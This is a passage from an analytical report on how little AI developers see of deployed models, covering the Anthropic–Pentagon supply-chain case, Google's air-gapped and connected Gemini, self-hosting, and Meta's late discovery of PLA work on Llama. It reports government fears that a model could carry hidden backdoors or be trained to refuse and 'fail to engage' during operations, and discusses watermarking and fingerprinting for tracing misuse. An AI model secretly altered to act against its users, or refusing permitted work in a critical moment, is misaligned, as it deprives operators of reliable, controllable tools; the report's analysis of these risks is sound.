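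Michael also objected that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Department at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either of the two prohibitions. By his account, Anthropic would have heard about some of the most sensitive uses before they took place, which is far more than it could learn from the model. It is easy to see why a military commander would refuse to call a supplier in the middle of an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

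Lin rejected the idea that a supplier becomes a potential adversary when it "asks probing questions". Her ruling protects Anthropic from one penalty for asking, but it does not require the Department to answer. Other suppliers could reasonably conclude that asking how a military customer uses their models hurts their business.

### The government's fear of the next version

The government at first feared live interference. Michael warned in his assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors. On 17 March he declared that the company was reasonably likely to change Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers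 were writing that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it, to reflect the company's moral and political judgments.

Lin took the change as evidence that the original reasons were a pretext, and found that the Department had acted to punish Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also noted that the file contained no explanation of why the Department's own testing would fail to catch hidden biases. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

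The argument has shifted, but its final version may still be reasonable. Testers see only the behaviour that their prompts bring out, so they could miss a change that appears in rare circumstances. Lin herself accepted that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip unwanted functions into an update undetected. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

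The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, decided that case on 25 September 2026. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of the three judges upheld the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

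Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, pointed to restrictions that Anthropic acknowledged building into Claude to stop it from performing certain tasks. These had blocked some requests by government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his conclusion that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". In his view, the Department could therefore reasonably worry that a critical defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. Katsas also cited the disagreement over the military operation, which had left the Department unsure whether the model would perform as expected.

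His reasoning applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The developer's motive makes no practical difference to an officer whose system stops in the middle of an engagement.

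The evidence of past refusals is weaker than the principle. The CDC refusals that Lin examined came from a commercial model with stricter safeguards than Claude Gov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the D.C. Circuit relied on. If a customer's complaint about a refusal can count against the developer even after a successful fix, developers have another reason to worry about what they put in writing when a government customer reports a fault.

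Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the statute far too broadly. She said Congress had passed it to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and she did not see an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product as that kind of threat. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

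The openness Henderson insisted on also matters in practice. If a developer announces what its model will refuse, the Department can test for those refusals, plan around them or buy from someone else, none of which it can do reliably when the developer hides a change. But an announced restriction can have unannounced effects, as the CDC found, and the majority's worry about a system that fails at the wrong moment applies to announced restrictions as well as hidden changes.

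On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Meanwhile, the Department may continue removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

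### Influence without sight

The two rulings are legally compatible because Congress worded the statutes differently. The statute Lin applied requires a risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit majority held that training restrictions into a model counts as manipulating it. The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's decision.

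The rulings' accounts of the technology are also compatible, because a developer can greatly influence a model's behaviour on a classified network while knowing almost nothing about that behaviour. Anthropic shapes Claude Gov's tendencies during training, and they continue to operate on the Department's systems without any connection to the company. To find out how those tendencies work in practice, Anthropic would need such a connection or someone willing to report back.

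This also resolves an apparent contradiction between the courts. Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means, while Katsas wrote that it could enforce restrictions through training. Lin was describing a model already in use, and Katsas was thinking of what Anthropic could build into a model before delivery. Even then, a new version has no effect until the Department has tested and accepted it, and an unwilling customer can keep the old one.

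A developer that doesn't know how its model is used is also likely to misjudge how to shape the model's behaviour. Suppose Anthropic decided to train the next Claude Gov to refuse requests to select human targets without a person's approval. It would have to guess what such requests look like in real military work. If its guess was too broad, the model would refuse legitimate tasks, such as summarising a report on an enemy's missile sites, and Anthropic would hear of it only if the Department complained. Anthropic would probably hear nothing if its guess was too narrow and the model helped with what the training was meant to prevent.

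The Department can keep a complete record of what its staff ask Claude and what Claude answers, but it can't tell from that record what Anthropic changed in training, or why. What each side couldn't see affected the negotiations. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models, including "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic had gained that knowledge by training and testing them itself. The Department had used Claude in military work, but Anthropic could not examine that use when it argued that the model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons.

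## What do vendors see of commercial on-premises and sovereign-cloud deployments?

The public knows what Anthropic could see on the Department's systems only because the two sides went to court. Companies that sell AI for private data centres publish at least some of their documents. Google, for example, publishes contract terms, support rules and technical documentation for Google Distributed Cloud, which puts its Gemini models in a customer's building. These documents help show whether Google can read prompts, receives abuse flags, learns of faults and can change the model in use.

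Google made Gemini generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025, while the connected version was still in preview, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google says there is plenty of demand. In its survey of more than 1,400 senior IT leaders, 48 per cent were prioritising infrastructure that controls where data is kept, according to Tarre's *Google expands on-premises AI for sovereign data needs* (2026). Google sells such infrastructure, so it has an interest in that finding.

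### Gemini behind an air gap

According to Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud*, a marketing page, Google cannot remotely access the air-gapped version or shut it down. But customers do not run Gemini themselves. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* offers it only as part of a "Google-Operated Solution", in which the customer sends prompts through an interface and gets answers back. The customer receives no licence to the model and may not download any part of it.

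The marketing and the terms are compatible if Google's operators work inside the isolated network, presumably at the customer's site. Google would then be the host, and its operators could work near the logs while the people who train Gemini learn nothing from them. The terms do not specify what the operators may read. The support rules in Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air gapped* let the customer control any access to its data, so an engineer may have to repair the system without seeing any prompts.

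Google's policy on prohibited uses applies, but the terms contain nothing about abuse monitoring. They do not provide for anyone at Google to check prompts against the policy, or for automated flags to reach the company. The customer can loosen or switch off the safety filters where the service permits this, and is then solely responsible for the output.

Google may suspend a customer immediately on suspicion of certain violations, such as using Gemini's answers to build a similar model or offering the service to children. But it is unclear how Google would come to suspect a customer on a sealed network. If Google cannot shut the system down remotely, it would need its operators or the customer to carry out the suspension.

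The customer, by contrast, can have a very full record. In *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, Sambi (2026), the Google vice president responsible for the product, announced a gateway that logs every call to a model and promised customers "total control over your data". The terms back up part of this promise by barring Google from training models on customer data, including the model's answers, without permission.

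Customers can also fine-tune some models by training them further on their own data. Google owns the rights in a fine-tuned version of its model but may not access or use that version, even after the contract ends. This makes faults harder to investigate, because a fault caused by fine-tuning won't appear in Google's own copy of the model.

The terms are much more detailed about theft of the weights. The customer has to keep the machines in secured rooms, control and log access to them, escort visitors, and tell Google promptly if an unauthorised person gains access to the model. It also has to delete Google's models when it stops using the service. These clauses protect Google's property and make it less likely that someone will steal a model and use it unmonitored. The terms include no comparable duty to tell Google if the model gives a harmful answer.

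Updates take some physical effort. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, nobody can download the software directly into the isolated network, so someone has to download it over an ordinary internet connection first. For Gemini, Google's operators presumably handle the remaining steps, but the terms don't set a schedule.

Google charges for the air-gapped version partly by consumption, but the system calculates the charges locally and they do not appear in Google's online console, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. Google must presumably receive a total before it can send an invoice. That total might show that a ministry had doubled its use of Gemini, but not what the ministry used it for.

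### What the connected version sends out

The connected version of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud runs on a server that the customer buys to Google's specification and a Google technician sets up on site. According to Google Cloud's technical documentation, the model runs in confidential virtual machines, software environments whose memory the processor encrypts. Cloud customers normally use this encryption to stop the cloud company from reading their data. Here the customer owns the computer, so the encryption also hides Google's weights from the customer. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* advertises protection for both weights and prompts while they are in use.

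The server needs a constant internet connection so that Google can check for tampering with this environment. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the model shuts down until the connection is restored, so a customer cannot disconnect from Google for longer than that and keep using the model. Google could presumably also stop the model by refusing to complete the check, although its documentation describes the check as a security measure and does not mention using it against a customer.

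The same connection carries information about use. Google Cloud lists the measurements the system exports, including successful and failed requests, the number of different users, prompt and answer lengths, response times, and processor temperatures. The list does not include the text of prompts. However, logging is always on, and administrators view the logs through Google's online console. The documentation does not specify what a log entry contains or whether the team that develops Gemini uses any of this information.

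Google's marketing is more definite: *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* says customers can keep "all" their data on their premises. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, says nobody can view or modify users' prompts. Both claims may well be true of the prompts, but "all" cannot include the usage measurements, since the system exports them.

These measurements would help Google detect some faults. For example, if a new version of Gemini wrote much shorter summaries, the average answer length would fall and an attentive engineer might ask why. But none of the measurements would change if the summaries stayed the same length and left out a court order.

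Google has much more control over the connected version than visibility into it. It supplies, deploys and manages the software, while the customer manages the hardware. Google can therefore deliver a corrected model without waiting for someone to carry it into a sealed network, and customers that accept Google's management benefit from fixes to faults that other customers have reported.

### Self-hosted software, local operators and cloud companies

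The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere sell models that companies can run on their own computers. By default, the developer receives only what the contract requires or the customer chooses to send. A contract can also require customers to install updates. For example, Google's terms for software that air-gapped customers operate themselves (which excludes Gemini) require them to install each new release within 30 days of being told about it. A clause like this could let a developer get a fix to every compliant customer within about a month, but it would not help the developer find out what needed fixing.

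A reseller can act as an intermediary between the developer and the user. LaPan (2026), in *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*, announced that the American cloud company Cirrascale would supply Gemini on-premises, with or without an outside connection, and provide "dedicated support". It is unclear how this fits with the rule that Google operates every air-gapped Gemini system. Google may still run the model while Cirrascale deals with the customer, or the two companies may have agreed on different terms.

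Part of the appeal of a sovereign cloud is that a separate operator stands between the vendor and the customer. S3NS, a standalone French company, runs a version of Google's cloud in France on isolated infrastructure, which Google developed with the defence and technology group Thales. Google designed the service to keep working for up to 12 months if its connection to Google is cut, so there must normally be a connection. Google does not explain on its marketing page what passes through this connection or who can see prompts. It also does not say there whether S3NS offers Gemini, but it does mention processors for AI work. A customer could perhaps rent these to run an open-weight model, whose developer would have no connection to the service.

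On Microsoft's Azure and Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company, not the developer, monitors for abuse, and Microsoft exempts some customers from human review. Human review matters because automated flags can be wrong. For example, a hospital's questions about poisons can look like a poisoner's, but a person who read the whole exchange could often tell the difference. If Microsoft has stored no text, it has to ask the customer for an explanation or act on the automated result alone.

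The cloud company may also run a slightly different model from the one it received. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) used public documents to score seven hosting services on how openly they report such differences. Azure and Bedrock each met three of the four criteria. The hosts fell short mainly because they did not fully disclose compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, or changes made by the original developer. A developer that hears about a fault on someone else's cloud may therefore have to work out whether its own model or the host's version caused it.

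The table compares the five arrangements. The entries for self-hosted software describe the default, which a contract can change.

| Arrangement | Can the developer read prompts? | Does it receive abuse flags? | Does it learn of faults? | Can it change the running model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, air-gapped | Not remotely; the customer controls access on site | The terms provide for none | Mainly from support requests | Probably, through operators on site |
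| Gemini, connected | Google advertises that it cannot; the content of logs is undocumented | None among the listed exports | From error counts and support requests | Yes |
| Self-hosted software, such as Mistral's or Cohere's | No | No | Mainly from support requests | Only if the customer installs a new version |
| Sovereign cloud run by S3NS | Google's product page does not say | Google's product page does not say | Presumably through S3NS | Google's product page does not say |
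| Azure or Bedrock | No | The cloud company does; AWS may share metrics | From what customers or the cloud company pass on | It can supply a new version for the cloud company to run |

### What a support request can carry

Vendors still receive support requests in nearly all these arrangements. An organisation that will not let software report to the vendor automatically may still write when it needs help. It will therefore tend to write only about problems it has noticed and wants the vendor to solve.

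Google's procedure for air-gapped customers works well for an outage. The system sends administrators an error code, which they look up in the documentation. If they can't solve the problem, they use a tool that gathers settings, logs and measurements from the affected components into one file. According to Google Cloud's *Supportability*, the tool hides user names, network addresses, customer names and other sensitive details, and lists what it has hidden. Administrators can then inspect the file, get permission to share it and open a ticket. Customers on the more expensive support plan can expect a first response within 15 minutes if a service has stopped working.

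Suppose the social services office runs Gemini this way and the model leaves a court order out of a summary. The caseworker who notices cannot write to Google herself, since Google Cloud accepts requests only from administrators or technical staff whom the customer has designated. Her IT department has to try to fix the problem first, but it has no error code to look up, and the logs from the affected components will probably show a successful request.

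If the IT department does open a ticket, it has to leave out all customer data. That includes the case file and also the faulty summary, since the model's answers count as customer data. The rule sensibly keeps a family's court records out of a software company's ticketing system, but it also means the engineer has to work from a description of the fault without seeing an example.

The ticket would probably also get a low priority. Google's four priority levels range from an unusable service to a "fully usable" one, and a model that writes fluent but incomplete summaries is fully usable. Google could also treat a request for more complete summaries as a feature request, which it logs for consideration and then closes, with no obligation to act further. The terms warn customers that answers may be inaccurate, so the office could not easily argue that one bad summary was a breach.

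In some cases, Google may not hear about the problem. According to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions*, a partner company can run the air-gapped platform and support its users, while Google supports the partner. If the partner handles the first two levels of support, Google hears only about problems that the partner passes on. Partners are likely to pass on a crash they cannot fix, but they have less reason to pass on a bad summary if they can advise the caseworker to check the file.

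Misuse by the customer's own staff is even less likely to produce a ticket. If an official at the office used the model to search case files for information about his former wife, the model might work as he wanted, and he would not report himself. A manager who caught him might call the police or start disciplinary proceedings, but would have no technical problem to report to Google. Google would then not learn that the model helps with such searches, which might be useful to know for its other customers.

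Google does have a good feedback loop for hardware. When a component fails in an air-gapped data centre, the hardware partner finds the cause and reports it to Google, which can then notify the customer. Google and the partner also regularly review their installations. The air gap does not prevent this, because a report on a broken disk can be useful without revealing any customer data, such as the case files of families.

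Customers can also tell Google about the quality of answers by joining a user research programme, or by testing the service and publishing the results. But anyone who publishes must include everything needed to repeat the test, which is impossible if the test used secret files. They must also let Google test their own public products in return. Such limits are common. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers restrict benchmarking, or prohibit competitive uses in ways that may discourage outside testing.

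The office could get around the ban on customer data by inventing a case file that causes the same omission. An engineer could then reproduce the fault on Google's own servers, provided the office had not fine-tuned the model. But someone at the office would have to write a long, realistic file, and perhaps several before one triggered the fault. The office could instead solve its own problem by telling caseworkers to look for court orders themselves.

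## How did Meta learn of Chinese military-linked work on Llama?

Google has a list of its air-gapped customers, but Meta has no list of the organisations that run Llama, its family of open-weight models. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had built a military tool on Llama. No public record shows that Meta discovered this itself, and its first known comment was a reply to journalists.

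### The tool and its test

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li et al., 2024) described the tool, ChatBIT, in a Chinese defence journal. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology, one at Minzu University, and two at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They wanted a model that could help with open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, and argued that the models in use produced too much false information to be trusted for this work.

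The team made ChatBIT by fine-tuning Llama-13B, a model with 13 billion weights, on about 100,000 dialogue records it had collected online. They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had built on the same model. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four standard measures of how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer.

The paper concluded that ChatBIT gave more accurate and reliable information, but these scores are weak support for that. An answer can share most of its words with the reference and still get the key fact wrong. A model trained on military dialogues should also beat a general chatbot on military questions. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes one of the paper's examples, in which ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and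 Vicuna did not.

Reuters brought the paper to wide attention on 1 November 2024 with *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). Pomfret and Pang noted that the researchers hoped to extend ChatBIT to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions, but had not said whether anyone was using it yet.

Two details in the press coverage need correcting. Pomfret and Pang wrote that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung traces that figure to a claim about Vicuna, so it is not a measurement of ChatBIT. Some copies of the Reuters report also give the base model as Llama 2, but Zhang and colleagues name LLaMA-13B. The copy in OODA Loop's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* agrees with them. Reuters's release date of February 2023 also fits the first Llama, which Meta introduced in a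 paper dated 27 February.

### Twenty months from release to headline

Pomfret and Pang date the ChatBIT paper to June 2024, about 16 months after Meta released the Llama model. Cheung dates it to March, perhaps because it appeared in the journal's third issue of the year. If the June date is right, the Reuters report came four to five months after the paper and about 20 months after the model's release. By contrast, Anthropic took ten days to work out the extent of the 2025 espionage campaign on its own service.

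GZERO Media credits Reuters with the first report. Sunny Cheung, a China specialist at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, published an analysis the same day, and Reuters quoted him. It is unclear from the two accounts who found the paper first. Meta answered Reuters' questions but didn't say when it had learned of the work, so it knew no later than when Reuters contacted it. The US government may have known sooner, since a Pentagon spokesman told Reuters that it monitors competitors' capabilities, but there is no sign that it told Meta.

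The work became known because the researchers published it, and they named Llama as their base model. If they had described the model only as "a model with 13 billion parameters", Reuters could have reported on a Chinese military chatbot but might never have connected it to Meta.

Cheung found several other projects in the same way. Researchers at AVIC, a state aerospace and defence company, used Llama 2 to help choose settings for jamming enemy radar, and reported that this raised their scores in a simulation by about 25 to 31 per cent. A research institute under NORINCO, an arms manufacturer, explored using Llama 2 for simulated troops in training exercises. Others wrote about using Llama in police work, including in the city of Yueqing. The AVIC paper came out in October 2024, only weeks before Cheung's analysis.

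We can measure the delay only in cases that surfaced, so twenty months should not be taken as typical or as a maximum. Many users would never publish, such as an intelligence service that relied on Llama in its operations or a gang that used it for fraud. A research project like ChatBIT could also disappear from view once the army put it into service, which is when it would matter most. Since the Reuters report, even academics have had a reason not to name the model they started from.

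Most lawful users wouldn't publish either, because they don't think they have a finding to report. Meta was more likely to hear about a military chatbot in Beijing, which is the kind of story journalists look for, than about a court order missing from a social services summary, which nobody looks for.

### Meta's reply and the American exception

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". The company said it took measures to prevent misuse. The Taipei Times (2024) printed a fuller version of the Reuters report, in which Meta also dismissed the role of a "single, and outdated" version of an American model as irrelevant to the competition with China. According to Mobile World Live, Meta added that Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American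 ones.

Meta was right that the model was old, as it had released Llama 3.1 in July and Llama 3.2 in September. But the model was old partly because Meta learned of the work so late. A developer that learns of misuse 20 months late will nearly always have newer models, and by then people may have begun misusing those too. The AVIC and NORINCO researchers, for example, had already moved to Llama 2.

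Joelle Pineau, a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that ChatBIT was significant. She called its 100,000 dialogues "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, on which developers train large models. Her doubts about the results are reasonable, but the comparison is misleading because fine-tuning needs far less data than training a model from scratch, and the Chinese team started from a model Meta had already trained on a trillion tokens. Needing less data is one of the main attractions of open weights for all users, including prohibited ones.

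On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024), which named 14 partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril, and did not mention ChatBIT. One partner, Scale AI, was fine-tuning Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta is unlikely to have recruited 14 companies in three days, so it had probably planned the announcement before the story broke. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Llama's licence still ruled out military applications.

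The announcement changed who was allowed to use Llama, but it did not let Meta see what they did with it. IBM, another partner, was bringing Llama to national security agencies in data centres the agencies managed themselves. Meta could at least ask IBM how the work was going, but it would be no more able to see an American analyst's prompts than a Chinese analyst's.

### A ban without a means of enforcement

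Llama's terms prohibited use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". To enforce them, Meta would have had to find a breach, identify the people responsible and impose consequences on them. Reuters and Cheung had in effect done the first two, but Meta still had no practical way to do the third.

If Meta had declared that the researchers had lost their licence, the model file on their computers would still have worked. A lawsuit would have needed a court able and willing to bind a Chinese military academy. A clause requiring users to report misuse would have depended on the people misusing the model to report themselves. Refusing the researchers the next Llama would have achieved little, since they could have got a copy from somebody else.

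RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, likewise said Llama 3's ban on military use is challenging to enforce, because people can modify a released model for other purposes. Cheung calls use restrictions like this one "paper tigers". Tse and colleagues also report that people who modify a model and upload the result to a public platform do not reliably keep the original use restrictions, so a later user may never see Meta's terms.

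A licence can still restrain companies that have lawyers and could lose government contracts. American defence contractors presumably cared whether Meta permitted their work, since otherwise the announcement of 4 November would have had little point. But the ban mainly restrains users who would probably also tell Meta how they use Llama if it asked, and it doesn't help Meta see what the others are doing.

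The most important decision therefore comes before release, and Meta still favours openness for at least some models. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, partly to compete with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models have come close to the best American ones. If PLA researchers now prefer those models, Meta will learn even less about military use of AI from papers about Llama, and DeepSeek will be no better able to see how its own downloaded models are used.

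### What an open-weight developer can still find out

Tse and colleagues concede that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release remain underdeveloped, and cite Meta's own safety framework as acknowledging this. They concede it even though one of the two organisations behind their work, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models and so has reason to play the problem down. They discuss modified public versions, watermarks and fingerprints. The other entries in the table are inferences from what each kind of record contains.

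| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | The purpose, the base model and sometimes the data and results | Secret, criminal or routine use; whether anyone adopted the tool |
| Journalism | Uses that somebody noticed and thought newsworthy | Ordinary faults; how common a use is |
| Public derivatives (modified versions that people upload) | What people have built, including versions without safeguards | Private versions; what people do with the public ones |
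| Download counts | Rough interest in a model, and changes in it | Who runs it, for what, or how many copies they make |
| Procurement records | Which public bodies plan to buy a system, and sometimes which model it uses | Secret contracts, free downloads and how well the system works |
| Watermarks | That a particular text or image probably came from the model | Anything that stays private or has lost its mark |
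| Fingerprints | That a system someone can examine probably descends from the model | Systems that nobody outside can examine; how people use them |

Download counts are the closest equivalent to a hosted service's usage figures, but they are much less informative. A single download might serve an entire ministry, and automated tests might generate a thousand. Researchers at a PLA institute could also get a copy from a colleague without adding to the count. Reuters did not report how the ChatBIT team got its copy.

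Publicly shared derivatives of open models have revealed serious misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and that people have fine-tuned many open models specifically for harmful tasks. Developers can use these findings to decide which abilities to remove before their next release. Researchers are also trying to build a searchable atlas of public repositories that would show which models descend from which. ChatBIT would appear in it only if its makers had uploaded the model.

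A watermark is a pattern in a model's output that people don't notice but a detector can find. For example, software can slightly favour certain words as the model writes text. A hosting developer can run this software on every answer, but someone with the weights can leave it out. The developer can instead train the pattern into the weights, though further fine-tuning may then remove it. Bengio and colleagues add that people can forge watermarks, so a watermark could also point to the wrong model. A watermark would have been little use against ChatBIT, because the answers it gave an intelligence analyst would normally stay inside the office, where Meta could not run its detector on them.

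Fingerprints identify the model itself. A developer might train its model to give an odd, fixed reply to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on a chatbot it suspects is a copy or derivative. Other methods compare the weights of two models to tell whether one was derived from the other. Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat such methods with some effort, but think the methods make anonymous misuse harder. Fingerprints would work best on a commercial product that anyone can query. To test ChatBIT, Meta would first have needed access to it, and its creators had already disclosed that it was built on Llama.

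Tse and colleagues also suggest that companies share early warnings. OpenAI came across some of this information by accident, when its users edited code for a surveillance tool that ran on Llama. A formal arrangement could pass such discoveries on sooner, but someone would still have to make them. Tse and colleagues think indirect signals can reveal kinds of misuse but do not close the gap in what developers can see.

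An open-weight developer can also gather direct evidence before it releases the weights. In 2026, Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A developer that runs its own API during such a period can watch real use and correct the problems it finds. But ChatBIT came to light 20 months after the release of its base model, so the period would have to be very long to catch a similar case. Anyone planning a prohibited use could also wait for the weights.

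### Can outsiders find what the developer misses?

Supporters of open weights reply that a developer benefits in return for losing sight of traffic, because more people look for faults and so find and fix them sooner. Tse and colleagues note that outsiders can also check the developer's claims and rehearse attacks with the same tools a real attacker would use. Some research on a model's internal workings is impossible through an API. Tse and colleagues add that these benefits depend on enough people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. They support the argument with other scholarship but do not examine a case in which outsiders found a fault that a closed developer would have missed.

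The Chinese papers gave Meta a little feedback on Llama. Cheung reports that the researchers criticised the model's limited knowledge of military strategy and security work, and said it missed nuances of Chinese because it had been trained on too little Chinese text. Meta had forbidden these people to do the work, but it probably would not have received their criticisms if it had kept the model closed. It may well have known about both weaknesses already, and ChatBIT's makers published a remedy for military users that Meta would hardly have wanted.

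Outside testing works less well for faults that customers introduce, often unintentionally. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, and researchers who test Meta's original model would not see the damage. A hospital that fine-tuned Llama on patient records could not safely publish its version for testing, because the model might repeat parts of the records.

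## Can hosted traffic stand in for the uses a developer cannot see?

A developer that cannot monitor a hospital's copy of its model can still monitor the copies on its own servers. If customers on those servers use the model much as the hospital does, the developer may find most of the problems the hospital has with the model without seeing any of the hospital's prompts. This works fairly well for common faults in ordinary office work, but badly for the unusual or dangerous tasks that lead many customers to host a model themselves.

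### The case for relying on hosted traffic

A self-hosted model often has the same weights as the hosted version. If the hosted version gives the wrong maximum dose of a drug, a hospital's self-hosted copy will probably give the same wrong dose.

So many people use hosted services that even rare faults come up often. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) report in *How People Use ChatGPT* that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, a fault that occurred once in ten million messages would have appeared about 1,800 times a week. In a hospital whose staff sent 30,000 messages a day, it would appear, on average, once in almost a year.

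People in very different jobs also ask for similar things. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues found that "getting information" and "making decisions and solving problems" were among the five most common work activities in nearly every occupation. Writing made up 40 per cent of work-related messages in June 2025. Ministry staff redraft letters and condense reports too, so if a model did either task badly, the problem would probably show up first among hosted customers.

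New samples of hosted traffic also contain few new tasks. For its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) matched a sample of one million February 2026 conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. Almost all the tasks it found had appeared in earlier samples, so a developer might conclude that it has already seen most kinds of work.

The same report also contains evidence against that conclusion. Anthropic had seen people use Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in only about 49 per cent of jobs. Many of the rest are physical jobs unsuited to a chatbot, but the lack of new tasks may simply mean that the same kinds of customer keep doing the same kinds of work.

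Hosted traffic can fully stand in for hidden use only if the hidden tasks resemble the hosted ones, the model is the same (with no fine-tuning, compression or missing filters), and the failures are detectable in the developer's logs.

### Who uses hosted models, and for what

Even two groups of hosted users can use a developer's models quite differently. According to Anthropic's January 2026 report, computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, accounted for 34 per cent of conversations in its chat app, Claude.ai, and 46 per cent of its API traffic in November 2025. Education was the second most common use in the chat app, while businesses increasingly used the API for office administration, such as processing documents and managing email.

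The two groups also differ in how closely people supervise the model. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses of the API were automated, compared with about half of chat app uses. The API figure had fallen sharply by February 2026, but API customers were still far more likely than chat users to hand over a whole task with little human involvement. When a program files Claude's answer in a database, the log has no record of the objection a person in a chat might have made to a bad answer.

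The subject of a conversation is therefore a poor guide to whether two uses are alike. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report compared people who produced blog posts and articles in its chat products with people who did so in Claude Code. The median chat had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Someone writing an article in chat typically has a dozen chances to catch a mistake before it is finished. If a ministry had an agent summarise case files overnight, the developer would learn little about that use from lawyers who go through one file at a time in a chat window.

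Business products might be a better substitute than consumer ones, though a sample of their traffic can miss rare uses. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. In a sample of about 17,500 conversations from consulting, they counted almost half of the work activities of people in that field as absent. But to avoid counting false detections, they ignored any activity that made up less than 0.05 per cent of a sample, so an activity could have come up eight times and still counted as absent. More than a million companies use Copilot, so Microsoft might find plenty of examples of a rare activity if it searched all the traffic.

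*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The American public companies that had adopted it were larger and spent more on research than those that had not, so they may be a poor guide to how a county social services office uses AI. Specialised work also leaves fewer examples than its number of users would suggest. According to TechInformed's report on the same study, legal, regulatory, financial and tax tasks had substantial numbers of users but generated fewer messages than technical work or drafting.

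The table sets out what each study found and whose use it left out.

| Hosted service | What people used it for | Not in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer plans | 73% of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work; 4.2% of messages concerned programming | Business, Enterprise and Education plans; under-18s; people who opted out of training; deleted chats; banned accounts |
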